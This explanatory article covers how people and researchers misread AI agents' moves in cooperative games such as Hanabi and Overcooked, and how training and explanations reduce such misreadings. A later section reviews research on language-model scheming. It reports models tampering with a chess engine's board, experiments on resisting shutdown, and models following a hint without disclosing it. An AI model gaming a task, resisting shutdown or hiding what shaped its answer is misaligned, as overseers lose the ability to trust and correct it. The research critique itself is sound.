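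These swaps can mislead researchers in two ways. The agent could see your oldest card for several turns. If that card had been a playable green 4, the agent might have pointed it out earlier, and the position in the test would never have come up. Its response to an impossible history may be weak evidence about its normal play. A swap also changes more than one thing, such as how many green cards you hold and therefore what you would learn from the hint "green". Researchers can reduce both problems by repeating the test over many hands and preferring cards that the player has just drawn.

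The researcher can also replace you with a copy of the agent, giving it your cards and your view of the game. If the copy plays the red 4 too, the hint misled even the partner the agent was trained to play with, so the agent played badly. If the copy does something sensible, such as keeping the card, the hint may have worked under a convention you missed.

The next test uses partners trained from other seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in a training run). If these agents also keep the card, and so do most people who see the position, you probably misread a clear hint. If only the copy keeps it, the code is probably private. Agreement between seeds alone is weaker evidence of a clear hint, since the agents may share a code that people don't use.

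Testing one position in this way avoids a weakness of full games, where an unfamiliar partner can lead the agent into situations it never trained for. Full games are still a good first check. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* compares scores on Overcooked V2, a newer version of the kitchen benchmark. These are the averages for two of its six kitchens:

| Method | Kitchen 1: own partner | Kitchen 1: other seeds | Kitchen 2: own partner | Kitchen 2: other seeds |
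|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 | 35 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (writes its policy as code) | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

The self-play agents clearly depend on the partners they trained with. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of partners, has a much smaller gap in both kitchens, but only because its agents score poorly with every partner. A small gap is a good sign only when both scores are high, as they are for Claude Fable 5.1. Because that model writes its policies as ordinary programs, a researcher can also look up which condition triggered a puzzling move.

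Results also depend on the choice of test partners, since an agent that fails with one unfamiliar partner may still do well with others. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents with various rule-based partners. Most learned to play well only with partners they had met in training, but training with one of the rule-based partners produced a much more general policy.

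### Signaling and listening

Communication needs a message that depends on something and a partner who responds to it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, define these two parts separately:

- **Positive signaling:** an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or on what it does.
- **Positive listening:** a message changes how the agent that receives it behaves, compared with receiving no message.

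They acknowledge that both definitions are loose and that most agents able to communicate will meet them to some degree. Hanabi agents meet the first automatically, because a hint must be true and so depends on the cards. It is more useful to ask how strongly the choice of hint depends on something beyond its literal content, such as whether a card is playable.

Mutual information measures the strength of such a dependence. For hints and playable cards, the formula is:

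I = Σ p(x, h) × log₂ [p(x, h) ÷ (p(x) × p(h))]

Here x is whether a card is playable, h is whether a hint touched it, and the sum runs over the four combinations. The result is in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If hints and playability are unrelated, p(x, h) equals p(x) × p(h), so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0.

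Three hypothetical agents each touch half of all cards, in games where 30% of cards are playable. For simplicity, this example leaves out what the color or rank itself reveals.

| Agent | Touched cards that are playable | Untouched cards that are playable | Information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hints arbitrarily | 30% | 30% | 0 bits |
| Touches cards to play | 55% | 5% | 0.24 bits |
| Touches cards not to play | 5% | 55% | 0.24 bits |

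For the last agent, 2.5% of all cards are touched and playable, 47.5% are touched and unplayable, 27.5% are untouched and playable, and 22.5% are untouched and unplayable. The corresponding terms are −0.065, 0.209, 0.240 and −0.143, which add up to about 0.24 bits. Knowing for certain whether a card is playable would provide 0.88 bits, so these hints provide more than a quarter of that information.

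The second and third agents have the same mutual information score because it measures how much information a hint conveys, not what the hint means. A human who plays touched cards will succeed 55% of the time with the second agent, 30% with the arbitrary agent, and 5% with the third. The third agent's hints are thus more informative than arbitrary ones, but also more harmful to someone who assumes the usual meaning.

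A player will find it hard to tell the arbitrary agent from the reversed one. Three touched cards in a row will all fail, losing the game, 34% of the time with the arbitrary agent and 86% of the time with the reversed one, which is only 2.5 times as often. A researcher who checks 200 touched cards can tell the agents apart with little doubt, because about 60 should be playable with the arbitrary agent and 10 with the reversed one. Small samples can mislead researchers too. With only 20 cards, arbitrary hints will appear to carry about 0.04 bits of information on average, just by chance.

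### Messages that nobody uses

Even if an agent's message carries information, the agent may not have learned to send it for anyone's benefit. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sees a table of payoffs that changes every round, sends a message and then chooses an action. In the smallest games, one agent's messages clearly indicated its next action. The mutual information between the two averaged 0.20, far above the level for random messages.

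The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before delivery so that no agent could learn anything from its partner. The measure still came out at 0.20.

The effect arose because the network used the same layers to produce actions and messages. To choose an action, these layers had to sort the payoff tables by which action suited each one, and the part that produced messages picked up the same sorting by accident. The effect appeared even when that part was untrained (0.17), and it almost vanished when actions and messages had separate networks (0.03).

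Someone watching these agents would see one announce a move and then make it, and could reasonably conclude that it was informing its partner. The announcement was accurate, but the partner's response played no part in producing it. Lowe and colleagues suspect this could happen wherever messages and actions share network layers, though they don't claim it is common. This finding doesn't carry over directly to Hanabi, where giving a hint is itself one of the actions the agent learns to choose based on their results.

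Researchers tested whether an agent listened to messages by changing a message, keeping everything else the same, and calculating whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the change made almost no difference. The payoff tables, which both agents could see, already predicted the other agent's action about as well as its message did.

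Correlation alone can also miss real listening. For example, a player might play a touched 4 when some stack has reached 3 and otherwise keep it. The hint "4" may show little relation to playing or keeping when averaged over many games, even though this player uses it every time. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example from their payoff games, and therefore recommend changing the message within a particular situation.

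The same test can settle whether the agent ignored your blue hint. You can go back one turn, give a different legal hint, and see whether the agent still names 4. If its move never changes, it did not respond to your hint on that turn. It might still respond later, so the test should run for a few more turns.

Replacing a hint with an ordinary one that has different content, then checking whether the agent plays worse, is a safer test than deleting the hint. Lowe and colleagues warn against deletion because a neural network may fail when it receives an unfamiliar input, such as a blank message, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

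### Researchers over-read agents too

Researchers don't always run these tests before explaining an agent's behavior. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined explanations based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims about agents playing Atari games from 11 of them. Forty of these claims tried to explain the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim, which Atrey and colleagues couldn't see how anyone would test, was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

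The researchers tested three explanations by changing the game and watching the map. The best known is about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, supposedly because they learn to aim for it. The map of one agent did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included, the highlighting did not simply move with the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

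The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The map highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide. When the researchers froze the score, reset it or replaced it with random numbers, the agent's results changed by varying amounts while the maps stayed much the same. The maps therefore couldn't show how the agent used the score.

In the last test, the researchers, like the people they were criticizing, got an impression from watching the game. The map seemed to highlight nearby enemies more. When they measured this, they found no substantial relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

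These tests discredit the maps as evidence more than they refute the strategies. The Breakout test tracked where the highlighting went, not where the agent sent the ball, and all the agents were trained with the same method. An agent could still aim at some tunnels, but anyone who claims this would need to show that its shots follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

Claims about language models have raised the same problem with higher stakes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, reviews research on scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In a famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Such stories seemed convincing until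 the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. One of their examples, which resembles the Kasparov case, is an experiment in which language models played chess against a strong program. The researchers counted a model as hacking if it tampered with the game, but they also counted unexpected moves, because "it may be trying to confuse the engine". Summerfield and colleagues point out that such a move may simply have been a bad one. They accept the main finding for one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

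They also propose a control for experiments that give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and treat its wavering as a sign that it resists shutdown. Researchers could also give the model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the first result shows how it handles contradictions, not that it wants to survive.

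Defenders of this research agree that claims about how often a model misbehaves need proper controls. But they argue that a single case can disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, or show that the model is capable of something if the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident. They also defend using words like "goals" and "beliefs" to describe models. If a model consistently plays a character with certain goals, describing those goals helps people predict what it will do, and deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs.

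Dennett's account of the intentional stance supports that last reply, as long as the description leads to predictions that could fail. The odd chess moves don't meet this condition by themselves, because a move meant to confuse and a blunder look alike. If the model made such moves no more often when it was losing to a strong engine than in ordinary games, the simpler explanation would be enough.

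Another response has been to look for scheming outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of the criticisms, including that experiments may not resemble real use. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

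This answers the objection that the behavior occurs only in contrived scenarios, but it is less helpful for telling a scheme from an accident. The count includes behavior that merely resembles scheming or might lead to it, such as a model acting against a user's instructions without hiding anything. Users also chose what to post, often with captions explaining what they thought the model was doing, so their misreadings could affect which cases the researchers found. The researchers scored the evidence for each incident, which should remove some of these errors, but a transcript, like a Hanabi log, contains only what the model did on that occasion.

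### Asking the agent

A language model's written reasons don't settle the matter either, because they can leave out what influenced the answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. Assuming that they were hiding the hint's influence would be another misattribution, since nobody knows how often honest reasoning would leave it out.

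A model's reasoning is sometimes barely readable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, read out an example that included the phrase "disclaim overshadow intangible" and asked, "did it scheme or not?"

A written reason is still useful as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a Hanabi agent writes that it is naming 4 because the other red 4 is gone. A researcher can put that card back in the deck and run the turn again. If the agent still names 4 and now gives a different reason, the first reason probably didn't produce the hint.

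## Can agents or instructions be changed so that fewer moves are misread?

Rerunning a turn can explain why a hint was misread, but only after the card is lost. To prevent misreadings, designers can change how the agent behaves or what its partner knows about it. They can change the agent's behavior by removing private meanings from its moves or replacing them with meanings that people already expect.

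### Off-belief learning, step by step

Other-Play stops agents from attaching private meanings to interchangeable labels such as colors, but it doesn't stop other arbitrary codes. Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to block those too. An agent trained this way interprets every past move as if a fixed policy had produced it, while expecting its partner to cooperate from then on. At level 1 the fixed policy is random play, so the agent infers almost nothing from a past hint beyond its literal content.

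In Hanabi, the training works like this:

1. Random players play many games. From these, a network called the belief model learns to guess a player's own cards from everything that player has seen.
2. The learning agent reaches a turn and chooses an action, such as playing a red card that its partner has just pointed out.
3. The training program copies the game and replaces the agent's hand with one drawn from the belief model. The new hand fits all the hints so far.
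4. The program carries out the action in the copy, and the partner responds with its current policy.
5. The program adds the points from these two moves to the agent's estimate of what it will earn from its next turn onward. It then adjusts the value of the action toward that total.
6. The real game continues with the real hand.

The swapped hand keeps hints from acquiring private meanings. Suppose the partner happens to point out red cards slightly more often when they are playable. In ordinary self-play, this habit could grow into a code. In off-belief learning, the agent's plays succeed or fail on hands drawn from the belief model, where a hinted card is playable no more often than the hint's literal content implies. Trusting the habit doesn't improve the agent's results, so the partner has no incentive to strengthen it.

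In the two-code game, where "color" and "rank" could each come to mean "play", the receiver would average 0.5 whatever it did after either word, so neither code would get started. Hu and colleagues prove that a given starting policy leads to only one solution, provided that players take turns and the game has a limited length. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent. They also explain that giving self-play agents a correct list of what each hint literally implies would not be enough, because the agents would still build conventions on top of it.

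Level 1 agents still communicate, because they expect their partner to use facts well. In this team's version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, and a correct guess earns 10. Level 1 agents did this every time and scored 5 with any partner produced by the same method.

In Hanabi, level 1 agents scored 20.9 both with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs. They had fully identified more than 60% of the cards they played, and most of the rest were safe to play. But they used up hint tokens quickly, and late in the game they sometimes risked a spare life by playing a card they knew nothing about. A human partner might think the agent had worked something out from their hints, so people can still misread the moves of an agent without conventions.

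The method is also less suited to Overcooked. It changes what an agent infers about hidden information from past moves, and the kitchen's state isn't hidden. The cooks move at the same time, which the proof doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as turns taken one after another in secret, but the order a designer picks can change which policy the agents learn.

### What the higher levels add back

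The level 2 belief model learns from the games of level 1 agents instead of those of random agents. Level 1 agents often describe a card with two hints, and they start with color or rank depending on which gives the partner the better chance of having a playable card. They don't use this order as a message, but it carries information that the level 2 belief model learns. Level 2 agents then act on that information, and later levels reinforce this into a convention.

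An incidental habit again acquires a meaning, as it does in self-play, but here every training run starts from the same habit, so the runs develop nearly the same convention. Small errors can still accumulate. In the cat-and-dog game, the higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well.

The researchers paired these agents with Clone Bot, a network that imitates human players from an online game site, to estimate how well the agents would play with people. Level 1 averaged 13.6 points, level 2 averaged 16.0, and level 4 averaged 16.8, while Other-Play averaged 8.6. In three-player games, level 2 scored best. Most of the benefit for a humanlike partner therefore seems to come from the first step of added inference.

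That fits the high ratings players gave off-belief agents in the 2025 experiment. The method needs no data from human games, and each training run used only four or five graphics processors. But nobody designed the resulting conventions to match human ones, so any match is partly luck.

### Giving moves the meanings people expect

Another approach leaves meaning in the agent's moves and tries to make the human's reading correct. The method in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* begins with a network that imitates play from about 240,000 human games. It then has three steps:

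1. **Build better models of people.** A search program simulates the results of each legal move and balances the expected score against how likely a human would be to choose it. Changing the balance produces models of players with different strengths.
2. **Train a partner for them.** The agent learns to play with these models, and receives a bonus for choosing moves that humans would choose.
3. **Search during the game.** The agent simulates a few moves ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but otherwise stays close to its training.

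The bonus in the second step deals directly with ties. The agent picks the action with the highest value of Q + 0.1 × ln(p), where Q is the score it expects and p is the probability that the imitation network gives to the action. Say two hints point to the same blue 1 and the agent expects the same score from either. If the network thinks a human would name "1" with probability 0.6 and "blue" with probability 0.1, the bonus favors "1" by about 0.18 points:

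0.1 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18

The agent will name "1" unless it expects "blue" to earn at least that much more. Human habit thus determines a choice that ordinary training would have left to chance.

The tests with human players support training on human games more than they support these refinements. With 56 players of mixed experience, the agent averaged 17.2 points. A simpler agent, trained only to play with the imitation network, averaged 16.7, not a significant difference. When experts played repeatedly with both agents, the averages were 22.2 and 21.2 (p = 0.097). The simpler agent had scored 23.2 with the imitation network, and the researchers take this as a sign that it had learned to exploit the network's quirks.

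The method requires a lot of computation and many recorded human games. Generating the games for the first step took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and few tasks have so many human games on record. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore call for methods that can work with less.

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, replaced the human games with a written instruction. Their first test was a game with five balls, each worth plus or minus one point. Alice sees the values and names a number, and Bob takes a ball or ends the game. Ordinary training produced codes that worked perfectly but linked numbers to balls arbitrarily. When they gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs reached the natural solution, in which Bob took the ball Alice named and ended the game when she repeated a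 number.

The Hanabi experiments used two instructions. One said that a color hint means "play these cards", and the other said the same of rank hints. A language model was given the instruction and the partner's last move, and it answered yes or no to questions such as whether to play a certain card. These answers nudged the agent's choices during training, while the agent learned to play well from the game's reward. Using the language model cost about $200 for the whole project.

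Ten people then played one game with each of three agents: an ordinary agent, an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and the other instructed agent, whose instruction they had read.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost to three failed plays | Average when not lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, player not told | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
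| Instructed, player told | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

A lost game scores zero, so the last column can be calculated from the other two. It shows that knowing the instruction helped mainly by preventing lost games. Players who knew the code made fewer ruinous plays, as you would expect if they had been misreading hints before.

The table also shows that training toward a human convention had no visible benefit until people knew which convention it was. Both codes make sense to humans, but someone who knows neither instruction faces the two-code problem again. Ten games per row is a very small sample, with a standard error of about 3 points in the first two rows. No players received a description of the ordinary agent, so the test can't separate the benefit of a simple code from the benefit of being told about it.

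### Legible and predictable movement

A cook or a robot can't attach an instruction to every step, but either can move in ways that make its goal easier to guess. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that two of these ways, moving legibly and moving predictably, can conflict. Movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

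When a robot reaches for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together, the direct path is predictable, but for most of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, you know the target early, but you wouldn't have expected that path.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reports an online test of this in which 432 people watched videos of a dot, a robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. People identified the target sooner and more accurately when the path was legible than when it was direct (6.75 against 5.73 on a score combining speed and accuracy, where random guessing would give 2.5). They rated the direct path as closer to what they expected, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected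 the robot to reach, each described a different path, and one thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, a dot that swung out much too far lowered their confidence and made them more likely to believe it was heading for neither object, when it was in fact heading for one of them. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path may stray from the expected one.

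Designers can often make an agent's arbitrary choices easier to read without making the agent less efficient. Suppose a cook can reach the right-hand pot by stepping forward and then right, or right and then forward, and another pot lies equally far to the left. If the cook steps forward first, you can't tell which pot it wants, but if it steps right first, you can be 88% sure, as in the earlier two-pot example. Both routes are equally short, so a designer can have the cook step right first without lengthening its path.

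This works only when the cook is going somewhere. Making a purposeless pause look deliberate would only mislead people more.

Siu and colleagues argue that legibility matters more than predictability in Hanabi, because partners depend on each other's hints. Eger's Intentional agent applied a version of legibility by rejecting any hint that might lead its partner to play the wrong card. After their larger experiment, Siu and colleagues recommended that training also discourage moves that look irrational, such as discarding a card that the agent knows is playable. This would make agents more predictable, but it would also discourage the occasional excellent move that looks odd.

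### Explaining the agent during play

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations in the building game Minecraft. Thirty people each built a house three times with help from an agent that gathered and crafted materials. They thought they had three different agents, but the program was the same each time and only the explanation changed. They saw no explanation in one game, a short phrase giving the agent's current decision in another, and the small decision tree that produced the decision in the third.

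The 13 slower players, whom the researchers classed as novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than without it, but the tree didn't help them. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations, probably because reading them was distracting.

In a separate study, 48 people watched the agent and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand its current decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. The tree therefore improved people's mental models the most, but it was not the explanation that sped up their work.

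People also rated the agent as more intelligent when they could see its tree. The program hadn't changed, so the explanation must have caused the difference. The higher ratings may be partly justified, since a predictable agent is more useful. But a designer could use such explanations to make an agent seem more intelligent without improving its moves.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), used a learned agent in Overcooked. It divided 38 people into groups that received no explanations, written explanations or spoken explanations over four sessions. One part of the agent chose among twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and another part carried out the steps. The explanations reported which subtask the agent had chosen.

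The explanations had no significant effect on performance, although players who received them tended to improve faster. Spoken explanations, but not written ones, reduced players' sense of a bond with the agent. Based on the ratings, Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech led people to expect a real partnership, which the agent couldn't provide, but they didn't measure this directly.

Their description of the agent shows how a true explanation can still mislead. The agent chose its subtask anew at every time step, based only on what it observed at that moment, with no plan and no record of why it switched. If a person tells you "I'm getting an onion", you can reasonably fetch a dish and count on the onion arriving. The same words from this agent describe a choice that may be different a moment later, so a player who treats them as a promise reads too much into them.

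One of the twelve subtasks was "waiting/unknown". If a designer shortened this to "waiting", a cook that had frozen for no reason would be labeled with the purpose players tend to imagine anyway.

Explanations also usually leave out the small movements that people interpret. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write an Overcooked policy as readable if-then rules. Some rules predict what the partner will do, and others choose the agent's next job. A developer can look up which rule sent the cook for an onion. But a separate program picks the destination and the individual steps, so the rules don't explain why the cook went left around the counter. In the agent that Fernandes and Sardinha used, a neural network chose the individual steps.

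### Warning people that some moves mean nothing

The players in these experiments learned what an agent was doing or what its hints meant, but none of the experiments tested warning players that some moves mean nothing.

The running Hanabi example suggests that a vague warning would achieve little. The example has 1,000 cards, half with a partner who hints on purpose and half with one who hints arbitrarily. If you play every touched card, 180 plays succeed and 175 fail. If you know which partner is which and play only the cards that the purposeful one touches, 120 succeed and 35 fail. You make fewer successful plays, but successes exceed failures by 85 instead of 5.

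The same reasoning applies to one agent whose color hints mean "play" and whose rank hints carry only literal content. The warning "some of its hints are meaningless" leaves a player guessing about every hinted card, while "read its rank hints only for their literal content" removes most of the failures. To write the second warning, a designer must know which hints are arbitrary, which requires tests such as swapping a card and rerunning the turn. If a self-play agent's signals change meaning from one situation to the next, an accurate warning might be too long to use.

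One explanation at the start may not be enough for longer tasks. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, argue from case studies of teams working with AI agents that written goals and plans can remain available after their significance has changed. This problem matters less in Hanabi, where the code stays the same throughout a game, than for an agent that works on a project for weeks.

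### What is lost without conventions

Conventions save hints, so agents without them score lower. Level 1 off-belief agents score about 3.2 points less than level 4 agents when each plays with copies of itself. The gap is also about 3.2 points when each plays with Clone Bot, so a humanlike partner doesn't reduce it.

One likely reason is that a literal agent doesn't act on what people's hints imply. Removing private meanings from the agent's moves protects you from misreading them, but the agent can still miss what you meant.

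Experienced players have the most to lose. In the 2022 experiment, each player also had a game with a human expert, whom they didn't know and couldn't talk to. These are the average scores by the players' own level, leaving out two newcomers:

| Player | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the human-regularized agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beginner (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
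| Expert (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Two experts scored almost four points more together than an expert did with the better agent. The researchers attribute this gap partly to a few well-known sets of conventions, which experts can quickly recognize in each other's play. The training data also contained few expert games, so an agent trained on more expert games might close some of the gap.

In the first row, beginners did worse with human experts than with either agent, which weakens the case for expert conventions as a general solution. The groups are small and nobody recorded why the plays failed, but a beginner who doesn't know the finesse would naturally misread an expert who uses it. Conventions that help people who share them can hurt people who don't, whether the partner is a program or a person.

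A complete set of conventions isn't necessary either. Bard and colleagues note that people do well at Hanabi without agreeing on all their conventions beforehand. The objection is therefore strong against stopping at level 1, but much weaker against removing arbitrary codes and then adding a few meanings the partner knows.

Hu and Sadigh's experiment suggests an easy way to reduce misreadings. They trained one agent to use color hints to mean "play" and another to use rank hints, and both scored nearly 24 points when paired with copies of themselves. A designer could offer both agents and let the player choose a code before the game starts.
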